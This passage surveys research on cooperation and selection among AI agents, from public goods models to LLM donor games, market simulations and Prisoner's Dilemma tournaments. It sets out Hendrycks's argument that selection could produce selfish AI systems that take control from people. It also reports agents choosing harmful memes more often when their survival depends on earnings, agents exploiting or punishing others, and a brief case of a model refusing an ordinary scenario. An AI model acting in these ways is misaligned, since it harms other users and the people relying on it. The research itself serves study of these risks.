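| 48 | 24 | 45% | 53% | 71% |
| 48 | 2 | 0.2% | 7% | 88% |

If the number of cooperators needed for success grows with group size, large groups need far more cooperators to get started, settle at a lower share of cooperators and fail more often. If two cooperators are enough for a group of any size, cooperation starts more easily in large groups, and most of them succeed even though few members contribute. In that case, a low share of cooperators does not indicate a poor outcome. Peña and Nöldeke (2018) also question whether larger groups are generally less favourable to cooperation.

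Santos and Pacheco reached a similar overall conclusion from simulations with 50 individuals in groups of 4 to 48. Small groups cooperated more under both kinds of threshold, though the difference was smaller when the threshold was half the group. They therefore suggest that several climate agreements between small groups of countries may work better than one world summit. They also simulated individuals who each belonged to several groups of different sizes, and found that this variety raised the stable share of cooperators. Users whose agents depend on both small and large shared services may be in a similar position.

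### What people do in large groups

People often cooperate when these models predict that they won't. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest". Experiments with public goods games since the 1980s support his claim when the marginal return falls as the group grows, but not when the return stays the same.

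*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of four and ten with marginal returns of 0.30 and 0.75. Larger groups contributed less when they also had a lower marginal return. At the same marginal return, groups of ten contributed no less than groups of four, and if anything slightly more.

Ten people are still a small group, so Isaac, Walker and Williams repeated the comparison with groups of up to 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (1994). In 87 experiments, 1,908 students divided 50 tokens a round between a private account and a group account. Most took part over several weeks and earned extra points towards a course grade. With a marginal return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of four and ten. With a return of 0.75, group size made no discernible difference.

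Absent students may explain part of this result. Isaac and colleagues counted anyone who missed a round as contributing nothing, and in later rounds 35–45% of members were absent in groups of 100, compared with up to 60% in groups of four with a marginal return of 0.30. Absences cannot explain all of it, because in three further sessions, groups of 40 played all ten rounds in one sitting for cash and contributed even more than the groups of 40 that played for course credit.

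When the marginal return is held constant, increasing the group size also increases k. At a marginal return of 0.30, k is 1.2 in a group of four and 30 in a group of 100. If everyone contributes everything, each member gains 10 cents a round in the small group and $14.50 in the large one. A contributor in the small group breaks even if the other three give on average 78% as much, while in the large group 2.3% is enough. Isaac and colleagues suggest that people contribute in the hope that others will follow, and that they find this more promising when they need so little from others to break even. A group of 40 with a marginal return of 0.03 has the same k as the group of four, 1.2, and a break-even level of 83%. As they expected, contributions in such groups fell steeply, to levels like those of small groups with a marginal return of 0.30.

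But k alone does not determine how much people contribute either. Groups of four with a marginal return of 0.75 consistently contributed more than groups of ten with a marginal return of 0.30, although k = 3 in both cases.

The closest comparison to a fixed k = 2 is *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019). The experiment connected laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together for cash over ten rounds.

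| Group size | Marginal return | k | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

*Average contributions as a share of what people had in each round.*

With k = 2, people in groups of 100 contributed half as much as people in groups of eight. That drop fits the theory, but from Olson's argument we would expect almost no contributions when a contributor gets back only two cents per euro. At the same marginal return, groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60.

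Weimann and colleagues explain these results by how obvious the benefits of cooperation are to participants. They measure this as the marginal return minus 1/n, where 1/n is the return at which contributions would stop benefiting the group. The difference equals (k − 1)/n, so with k = 2 it falls from 0.125 in a group of eight to 0.01 in a group of 100. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results in the table, then tested it successfully in eight further combinations of group size and marginal return.

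Another way to isolate group size is to hold the main payoffs constant as players join. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) did this for four payoffs: what players get if all cooperate, if all defect, if one player alone defects and if one player alone cooperates. People played repeatedly with no fixed end. Cooperation fell as the number of players rose, which Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. The x^(n−1) term in the condition for strict conditional cooperators reflects the same problem, since each extra partner might defect.

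The human experiments test how willing people are to cooperate, but not what happens when they copy whoever earns most. Participants in the studies by Isaac and colleagues and by Weimann and colleagues saw their own earnings and the group's total or average contribution, but not who had contributed what, so they could not identify a successful individual to copy. Contributions did fall over time, but Weimann and colleagues point to a different cause, described in earlier work by Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cut back when they find that others give less than they do.

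The decline also depends on how many rounds are left. When Isaac and colleagues had groups of ten play 40 or 60 rounds, with a marginal return of 0.30, contributions started at 51–58% and fell much more slowly than in ten-round games. They ended at 7% in the 40-round games and 19% in the 60-round games. People apparently look ahead to the remaining rounds, as conditional cooperators who anticipate the last round would, but this doesn't stop them from cooperating at the start.

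### What the number of users changes

The calculations so far assume a very large user population. With few users, chance has more influence and a defector gains more from harming others.

The extra gain arises because an agent cannot be its own partner. A contributor's possible partners therefore include one contributor fewer than a defector's do. In a population of N users, the defector's average advantage in the public goods game becomes

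1 − (k/n)(N − n)/(N − 1).

With 512 users and k = 2, the correction is negligible. It raises the defector's advantage from 0.5 to 0.503 in groups of four, and from 0.969 to 0.973 in groups of 64. But if all users play in one group, N equals n and the defector's advantage is a full unit, however large k is.

Copying can then destroy cooperation even where contributing is in each user's own interest. Suppose the only two users play each other with k = 3, so that each unit contributed returns 1.5 to its contributor. If both contribute, they get 3 each. If one defects, it gets 2.5 and the other gets 1.5. The defector earns less than before but more than the other user, who then copies it, and both end up with 1. The two firms in the previous section ruined their profits in the same way by copying each other's output. This effect probably also contributed to the low cooperation that Santos and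 Pacheco found in their largest groups, which contained 48 of the 50 individuals.

As in the earlier fixation examples, chance can overturn a payoff advantage in a small population but hardly ever in a large one. One example uses groups of four with k = 2, the Fermi rule with β = 1, and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. If half the users start with agents that always contribute, those agents take over about 5% of the time in a population of 20 users, but only about once in 400,000 times in a population of 100.

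Chance matters more when cooperators must reach a threshold before they spread. Strict conditional cooperators in groups of four must make up about 30% of users, which is six people out of 20 but 3,000 out of 10,000. A handful of users who happen to try the same setup could tip the small population, but not the large one. Santos and Pacheco saw such crossings when they simulated 50 individuals in groups of six, where each group needed three cooperators to succeed. When the risk was high, the population spent most of its time in a largely cooperative state, even if it started with too few cooperators to get there by copying alone.

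## Selection among AI systems: the argument of 2023 and the first experiment of 2024

The calculations so far start from given setups and work out which one spreads. A broader question is what kind of AI systems would emerge if companies and users kept replacing less successful systems with variants of more successful ones. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that the result would be selfish systems that could eventually take control from people. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes tested a small part of this question on language models, and two market experiments followed in late 2026.

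### Hendrycks's argument

The argument's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that might otherwise guide development. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread, often at the expense of others, even if it has no such intention. A Selfish attitude, by contrast, is one that a user sets on purpose. The two can coincide, because an agent that serves its user at other people's expense may attract more users and so spread.

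Hendrycks bases the first premise on Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. AI systems will vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things and adapt general models to their own purposes. Some will also set weaker limits, telling an agent "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". The agent with the weaker limit has more options, so it will generally do better.

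The second condition, retention, requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. Developers already modify existing models, reuse training data and imitate rivals' designs.

The third condition is that some systems spread faster than others. People adopt AI systems that are useful, but also ones that only seem useful, for example because they tell users what they want to hear. A system that has become part of a company's daily operations is hard to switch off, so it is likely to last longer.

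Hendrycks justifies the three conditions with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. Suppose agent i has a trait z_i, such as the share of its resources that it gives away. It leaves w_i successors, whose average trait differs from its own by Δz_i. The population average then changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

The first term measures selection, and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures any change in the trait as it passes from one agent to the next. If all agents are alike, or all leave the same number of successors, the first term is zero. If successors do not resemble their predecessors at all, the second term cancels the first. The three conditions therefore allow selection to change the average, but Hendrycks needs the second premise to determine the direction of that change.

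Natural selection has often produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual mechanisms would protect people. Reciprocity, kin selection and group selection could all make AI systems cooperate with each other but not with people. Reciprocity would last only as long as people had something to offer in return. Kin selection favours relatives, and AI systems would be much more similar to each other than to people. Under group selection, groups made up only of AI systems would outcompete mixed ones once people no longer contributed anything.

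These arguments concern systems far more capable than people. They apply less to agents of similar ability that represent different users, because reciprocity could work between those agents much as it does between people.

### Can developers and buyers select for good conduct?

Developers and buyers choose AI systems on purpose, and could choose well-behaved ones. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, therefore compares AI systems to domestic animals. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by keeping aggressive animals from reproducing. Other breeders have selected for aggression, so the result depends on what breeders want. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. They agree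 that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without human control and competed for resources.

Boudry and Friederich add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers, who want safe flights, and flying has become much safer over the decades. Nuclear power has also become safer, contrary to early predictions that competition would lower its safety standards. They acknowledge that AI may be harder to control, because it has many more uses and engineers understand less about how it works.

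Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argued that companies mostly select what keeps them competitive, so their deliberate choices pass on competitive pressure instead of resisting it. If one developer removes selfish traits and this makes its system perform worse, another can build the more selfish and more successful version. Once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against it. Anyone who considers natural selection negligible would have to show that AI systems will adapt slowly, come in few kinds, and compete weakly with each other.

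The debate continued in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry objected that people still fully control the reproduction of today's systems. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answered that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can only judge a complex system by its behaviour, and their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepted that this carries some risk, but noted that animal breeders worked the same way for millennia. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, found the distinction useful but wanted measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system has become able to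 evolve.

Deliberate choice may not help in a social dilemma, because users who choose a considerate agent mostly protect others, while passengers who choose a safe airline protect themselves. The objection is therefore stronger against the prediction that AI systems will develop selfish drives of their own than against the prediction that users will adopt agents that harm others. Boudry and Friederich also credit regulation and liability law with making technologies safer, both of which can make users or companies pay for harm to others.

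*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats users' choices as one of several selection pressures, the forces that determine which traits survive. The most important at present is training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model step by step to score better on a set objective. Decisions by developers and users to discard agents that perform badly after release could become more relevant. Agents can also acquire harmful tendencies from human text, such as the mistaken belief that one side can gain only if the other loses.

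Competition is especially likely to favour traits such as aggression, deception and spite if success depends on doing better than others, because one agent's loss is then another's gain. Users who copy whoever earns more judge success in this relative way, as did the two firms that copied each other's output.

### Twelve agents and a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes examined whether cooperation would grow or collapse under this kind of selection. In their experiment, 12 agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds of a donor game. In each round the agents pair up, and one in each pair decides how much to give. The other receives twice that amount. Roles alternate, so an agent that gives in one round receives in the next. If nobody gave anything, every agent would finish with 10 units. If all donors gave everything they had, the average holding would be 15 units after the first round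 and would double in each later round, reaching 30,720 after the last.

Donors get nothing back from their recipients in the same round. Giving can benefit them only through reputation, an effect known as indirect reciprocity. A donor sees what share the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. To rule out direct repayment, Vallinder and Hughes wanted no two agents to meet twice. But because roles alternate, each agent has only six possible partners for 12 rounds, so some pairs must meet again. Agents still had little basis for repaying each other, since the prompt for each donation contains no information about earlier rounds beyond this chain of up to three rounds.

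Before the game, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, which it sees again whenever it decides on a donation. At the end of the game, the six agents with the most resources survive and keep their strategies. Six new agents receive the survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. The process continues for ten generations. Agents know from the start that the top half will survive, but not how many rounds they will play.

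If the boundary between generations stands for users dropping agents that do worse than their peers' agents, the rule is harsher than the Fermi rule, because everyone in the bottom half switches, however small the gap, and nobody in the top half does. It also copies strategies less exactly, since a new agent reads six of them and writes its own variation. Users cannot choose a different model or attitude, because all agents in a run use the same model and are prompted to maximise their own units.

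Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models, then repeated it with an option to punish. Instead of giving, a donor could spend some units to take away twice as many from the recipient.

| Model | Average resources over ten generations | Average change in share donated per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, if allowed | Effect of allowing punishment on resources |
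|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose | +4.35% | 0.06% | Increase |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose slightly at most | +1.23% | 14.29% | Large decrease |
| GPT-4o | Fell | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

One Claude strategy from the first generation opened by donating 40%, and one from the tenth opened by donating 62%. The equivalent GPT-4o strategies opened with 20% and 6%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* ranks GPT above Gemini in its summary of this experiment, but GPT-4o did worst in the original results. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these results are not evidence of how current models from the same companies would behave.

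Runs with the same model also differed widely. Cooperation took hold in only three of the five Claude runs, and several Gemini runs improved before cooperation collapsed. In the successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation takes hold only if it starts above a certain threshold, as with the conditional cooperators in the previous section. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because even if starting donations made no difference, the two failed runs would be the two with the lowest starting donations one time in ten.

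The experiment also does not show how much of the change was due to selection. In six generations of the best Claude run, the more generous agents were more likely to survive, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This difference between new agents and survivors belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

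Suppose 12 agents give away 40% on average, the six survivors give 42%, and the six new agents give 46%. If the survivors keep giving 42%, the average rises by four percentage points, to 44%. Selection accounts for two of those points, and the model's tendency to write more generous strategies accounts for the other two. To separate the two effects, Vallinder and Hughes would have needed to compare the strategies of new agents against a fixed population, which they leave to future work.

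Claude agents did better when they could punish, which is puzzling because they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four of the roughly 7,200 in five runs. The improvement may have come from the threat of punishment, which the prompt mentioned, or from chance differences between runs. Gemini agents punished far more often and destroyed much of what they could have shared.

In a further check, donations grew by a factor of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, and the overall pattern for each model stayed the same. In another, donors saw only the recipient's own last donation. Cooperation then increased less among Claude agents, and Gemini's small increase disappeared, so cooperation depended partly on how much agents could learn about each other's reputations.

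### Do markets select for bad conduct?

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included a comparison without selection, which Vallinder and Hughes had not done. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents an arithmetic problem, such as finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task.

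Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market charged 500 for a wrong answer, while the other charged nothing for mistakes but 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral condition without money, two random agents dropped out each round, and new agents with reworded prompts from other random agents replaced them. The agents had no information about payments or bankruptcy and got no feedback, so they could not adapt on purpose.

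| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |

*Averages over ten runs of each condition.*

In both markets, a typical agent at the start lost a little over 200 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Where tokens cost money, the agents that survived wrote little, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. In eight of ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single original agent. The model got more problems right when it wrote out its working, so selection for short answers also reduced accuracy, even though no rule rewarded wrong answers.

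Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points even in the neutral condition, where nothing favoured accurate agents. This was half the rise in the market that punished mistakes, so selection may not explain all of that market's improvement. With only ten runs, the neutral rise could be due to chance, or rewording the prompts may have improved them. The collapse in the token market is clearer evidence of selection, because it went against this upward trend.

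Pilgrim and colleagues describe their rule as a simplified version of how people try out prompts, drop those that do badly and copy those that do well. Their results partly support Boudry and Friederich, since selection produced accurate agents in the market that penalised mistakes. But selection also changed a trait that nobody had explicitly rewarded or penalised, and buyers who did not check the answers would not have noticed the change. This was not a social dilemma, because the agents did not interact, and the harm fell on whoever relied on the wrong answers.

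Competition can also change how agents behave without replacing any of them. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models posted internet memes about real events to earn karma, a score based on upvotes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented false claims as fact. In 70% of events, a harmful meme had the highest potential score if the agent posted it in a sympathetic community. But moderators removed 30% of harmful memes, and harmful memes earned less on average than harmless alternatives.

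When the prompt made an agent's survival in the market depend on its earnings, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate, for example, rose from 39% to 61%. The increase began in the first round, before the models could have learned which choices earned more. With three models, Sakib and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent advised a client instead of investing for itself, and harmful choices rose by a further nine points on average.

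All ten models also competed in a tournament. The three that chose harmful memes least often, in 22–23% of rounds, finished in the top three places, and the two that chose them most often, in 88% and 92% of rounds, finished last. Sakib and colleagues calculate that nine of the ten models would have earned more if each harmful choice had instead earned the model's own average result from a high-quality harmless meme.

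If users had copied the winners, harmful choices would probably have become rarer, but the experiment did not include copying. The link between good conduct and success is also less certain than it appears from the tournament. The top three included some of the most capable models, which may have done well for reasons other than good conduct. For models playing alone, Sakib and colleagues report a moderate correlation of 0.37 between avoiding harmful memes and higher returns, but the averages they list for each model give a correlation close to zero.

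After a removal, agents chose a harmful meme 63% of the time, compared with 35% after a round with no removal. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removals do not deter agents. But agents that often choose harmful memes also have more memes removed, so this difference would appear even if each removal made an agent slightly more cautious.

Harmful memes earned less because of the removal rate Sakib and colleagues chose. At a low enough rate, harmful memes would have had the highest earnings in most events, and users who copied the top earners would have spread them.

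## Two-player games, 2025 to 2026: cooperative agents usually win

In a social dilemma, an agent's payoff depends on how other agents respond to it, so retaliation can make selfishness unprofitable. In January 2025, Willis and colleagues tested this in repeated games between two agents. Cooperative agents usually displaced aggressive ones, and tests of eight newer models in 2026 gave much the same result. Most exceptions arose when aggressive agents started in the majority and moves sometimes went wrong.

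The game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent always scores more by defecting. Over a match of 1,000 rounds, a defector can lose far more than it gains if its opponent stops cooperating.

### From an attitude to a strategy

Willis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately, as follows:

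1. The model receives an attitude (Aggressive, Cooperative or Neutral) and writes a strategy in plain language. It writes 25 strategies for each attitude.
2. GPT-4o translates every strategy into a program, which then plays without consulting a model again.
3. Twelve users each hold one attitude. Every pair plays a match, for which each agent draws one of its attitude's 25 strategies at random.
4. Attitudes spread by the Moran process until all twelve users have the same one.

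Users therefore copy an attitude and not a particular strategy. They all use the same model, so their setups differ only in attitude.

Willis and colleagues used three kinds of prompt. The Default prompt explains the game directly. The Refine prompt also asks the model to criticise and rewrite its first strategy. The Prose prompt describes a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and only later asks the model to adapt its strategy to the game. One draft situation involved academics who could share or hide their findings, and Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. Claude stopped refusing when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

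Most Cooperative and Neutral strategies resembled Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Aggressive strategies typically defected in the first round. With the Default prompt, GPT-4o's Cooperative agents were conditional cooperators. They cooperated with each other in almost every round, but in only 37% of rounds against Aggressive agents.

### Why aggression loses from a balanced start

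The table gives the average points per round for GPT-4o with the Default prompt.

| Opponent | Aggressive agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Neutral agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An Aggressive agent earns more than any Cooperative opponent, by 2.09 to 1.55. Users who compared themselves only with their latest opponent would therefore copy aggression. But the Moran process compares totals over all matches, and Aggressive agents don't get the 3 points a round that the others earn when they play each other.

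If four users hold each attitude, an Aggressive agent meets three Aggressive, four Cooperative and four Neutral opponents. It earns (3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26)/11, or 2.08 points a round. Cooperative and Neutral agents earn 2.47 each, so other users are more likely to copy them.

Against an Aggressive opponent, however, aggression is the best reply, earning 1.81 compared with 1.55 for the other attitudes, so it becomes more competitive as more users adopt it. With eight Aggressive users and two users with each of the other attitudes, all three attitudes earn 1.94. Aggression earns more than the others if it spreads beyond eight users, and less if it falls below that number.

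With these payoffs, the Moran process should end with only Aggressive users in about 21% of runs from the balanced start and 61% of runs from the start with eight. Willis and colleagues ran each 100 times and observed 14% and 66%, differences that chance could explain.

Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) warned in a short conference version, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, that Aggressive equilibria could sustain themselves in this case. Whether they do depends on the number of users. If eleven of twelve users are Aggressive and one is Cooperative, the Cooperative attitude takes over about 8% of the time by the same calculation, as often as it would by chance. In a very large population, a few Cooperative users would almost never take over, because aggression keeps its advantage until about 24% of users have abandoned it.

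### Results for ten models

The benchmark for each result is the share of users who were Aggressive at the start. In the noisy runs, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

| Model and prompt | Balanced (33% at start) | Balanced, noisy | Aggressive majority (67% at start) | Aggressive majority, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
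| GPT-4o, Prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

*Share of runs that ended with only Aggressive users.*

Without noise, Aggressive agents never did better than their starting share. With the Default prompt, Claude's Aggressive agents were also the best reply to each other, but they earned only about 1.4 points a round against everyone else. Even with eight Aggressive users, Aggressive agents averaged 1.51 points a round and Cooperative agents averaged 1.84, which explains why Aggressive agents took over in only 36% of those runs.

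Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), running each condition 500 times. In the May study, each company's own model translated that company's strategies into code, so a model's coding skill could have affected its results. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) added four Chinese models and used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all the strategies.

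| Model | Balanced (33% at start) | Balanced, noisy | Aggressive majority (67% at start) | Aggressive majority, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9–16% | 38–42% | 37–48% | 72–75% |
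| Qwen3-Max | 1–14% | 29–44% | 19–43% | 58–77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2–18% | 25–31% | 17–57% | 55–63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8–23% | 35–41% | 45–70% | 66–80% |

*Share of runs that ended with only Aggressive users, from the lowest to the highest of the three prompts.*

In the May experiment, Cooperative was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve balanced, noiseless cases. Neutral came first in the other two, once by only four runs out of 500. In August, Cooperative and Neutral each came first in six of twelve cases.

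The number of cases that Cooperative wins is sensitive to small changes. It rose from six to nine when Zúñiga Bolívar had another model retranslate about a tenth of the August strategies. But the Aggressive share changed by at most four percentage points, and Aggressive was never the most common outcome. In most cases, whether Cooperative or Neutral wins matters little for welfare, because the two kinds of agent usually cooperate with each other almost all the time.

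The 500 runs reduce the role of chance in copying, but they all use the same 25 strategies for each attitude, and a model might write different ones if asked again. In the first version of the May paper, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. When Zúñiga Bolívar generated complete sets, one case changed from Neutral to Cooperative, which raised the number of Cooperative cases from nine to ten.

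### What noise does

Noise raised the Aggressive share of balanced runs for all ten models and every prompt, partly because it undermines Tit-for-Tat. If one of two Tit-for-Tat agents defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they can keep alternating until another accident stops them. With 10% noise, they cooperate only half the time in the long run, and their average falls from 3 points a round to 2.25. Two agents that always tried to cooperate would still average 2.89.

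Noise therefore reduces the advantage that retaliation gives cooperators. In a very large population that contains only Tit-for-Tat and agents that always defect, Tit-for-Tat spreads in noiseless 1,000-round matches if more than about 0.05% of users have it. With 10% noise, that threshold rises to about 12%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Cooperative strategies handled accidental defections worse than Tit-for-Tat would have. With the Default prompt, they earned 2.07 points a round against each other, compared with 2.62 for GPT-4o's. The Prose prompt raised Claude's figure to 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model understood accidental defections better when given a real-world situation.

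In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) followed such a breakdown move by move. Two agents running on the small model Gemma 3 cooperated until one defected in the sixth round to test the other. They then retaliated in different rounds, and from round 20 they both defected until the end. Messages helped agents recover. After both had defected, agents told only to maximise their own payoff had a 9% chance of cooperating again without messages and a 22% chance with them.

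Willis and colleagues offer another explanation for the effect of noise. In a noiseless game, a sudden defection must be deliberate, but in a noisy one it could be an accident, so agents have less reason to retaliate and mild aggression may go unpunished.

These results can be explained without assuming that noise favours aggression. In the noisy games, Aggressive agents never earned more than Cooperative ones against any kind of opponent, but the gap was usually smaller than without noise. When payoffs are closer, chance matters more, and results move towards the starting shares. Aggressive agents exceeded their starting share in only one noisy case, with 37% instead of 33%, which is well within the range of chance.

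Aggression sometimes gained an advantage in the newer experiments. With noise and an Aggressive majority, Aggressive agents ended above their 67% starting share in nine of 24 cases, eight of them by more than chance would normally explain. Their highest share was 77% in May, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prose prompt, and 80% in August, for GLM-5.1 with the same prompt. Even without noise, Gemini's Cooperative agents were easy to exploit with the Prose prompt, earning 0.99 points a round against Aggressive opponents, which earned 1.80.

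### What refinement does

Refinement raised the Aggressive share of balanced runs for all ten models, but the share stayed below the 33% expected by chance. Willis and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous because a routine technique for improving an agent's strategy can make aggression more competitive. The next table compares the Default and Refine prompts in noiseless games.

| Model | Balanced runs that end Aggressive | Points when two Aggressive agents meet | Aggressive agent's lead over a Cooperative opponent |
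|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% → 19% | 1.81 → 2.20 | 0.54 → 0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% → 16% | 1.56 → 1.87 | 0.01 → 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 23% | 1.00 → 2.43 | 0.00 → 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% → 21% | 1.23 → 1.49 | 0.01 → 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% → 27% | 1.99 → 2.16 | 0.00 → 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% → 4% | 1.02 → 1.07 | 0.01 → 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% → 16% | 1.34 → 1.51 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
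| Qwen3-Max | 1% → 12% | 1.00 → 1.77 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% → 13% | 1.07 → 1.59 | 0.00 → 0.15 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% → 23% | 1.75 → 1.83 | 0.07 → 0.24 |

*Payoffs are points per round.*

For some models, refined Aggressive agents succeeded mainly because they were less aggressive. Before refinement, Claude Sonnet 4.6's Aggressive agents defected constantly against each other. Afterward, they earned 2.43 of a possible 3 points against each other and barely exploited Cooperative agents. A population that ended up with these agents would lose much less than one that ended up with the unrefined version. The share of runs that end Aggressive is therefore a poor measure of welfare unless one also knows how the Aggressive agents behave.

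Gemini 2.5 Flash is more worrying. After refinement, its Aggressive agents still earned only 1.49 points from each other, but they were far better at exploiting Cooperative opponents, whom they beat by 0.82 points a round. When they started in the majority, they took over in 56% of noiseless runs, up from 24% before refinement.

### When a match could end at any moment

Retaliation works only if the match lasts long enough. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, matches were so long that losing a single round hardly mattered. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied how long agents could expect to keep playing.

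Their models chose each move during the match instead of writing a strategy in advance, and the prompt gave the history of the match and the probability of its ending. All the models were told to maximise their total score, so models and fixed strategies could spread, rather than attitudes. Most tournaments started with 24 agents, two each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies such as Tit-for-Tat. In each of five phases, every pair of agents played. After each phase, the number of agents of each type was multiplied by the square of the ratio between that type's score and the average score across types, then rounded.

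After every round, the match ended with a probability p of 10%, 25% or 75%, so matches lasted about ten, four or 1.3 rounds on average. Against an opponent that cooperates until the agent defects and then always defects, an agent that keeps cooperating can expect 3/p points in total, and one that always defects can expect 5 + (1 − p)/p. Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting when p is 10% (30 points to 14) or 25% (12 to 8), but less when p is 75% (4 to 5.3).

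| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation | Gemini: agents, first → last phase | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | GPT-4o mini: agents, first → last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 2 → 2 | 88% | 2 → 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 2 → 2 | 87% | 2 → 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 2 → 16 | 96% | 2 → 0 |

When matches became very short, Gemini stopped cooperating, in line with the calculation, but GPT-4o mini cooperated even more. By the third phase, GPT-4o mini had died out. Only Gemini and a version of Tit-for-Tat that opens with defection were left at the end, so in almost every match the players earned 1 point a round instead of the 3 they could have had. Copying can therefore make everyone worse off in two-player games too, if the players are unlikely to interact for long.

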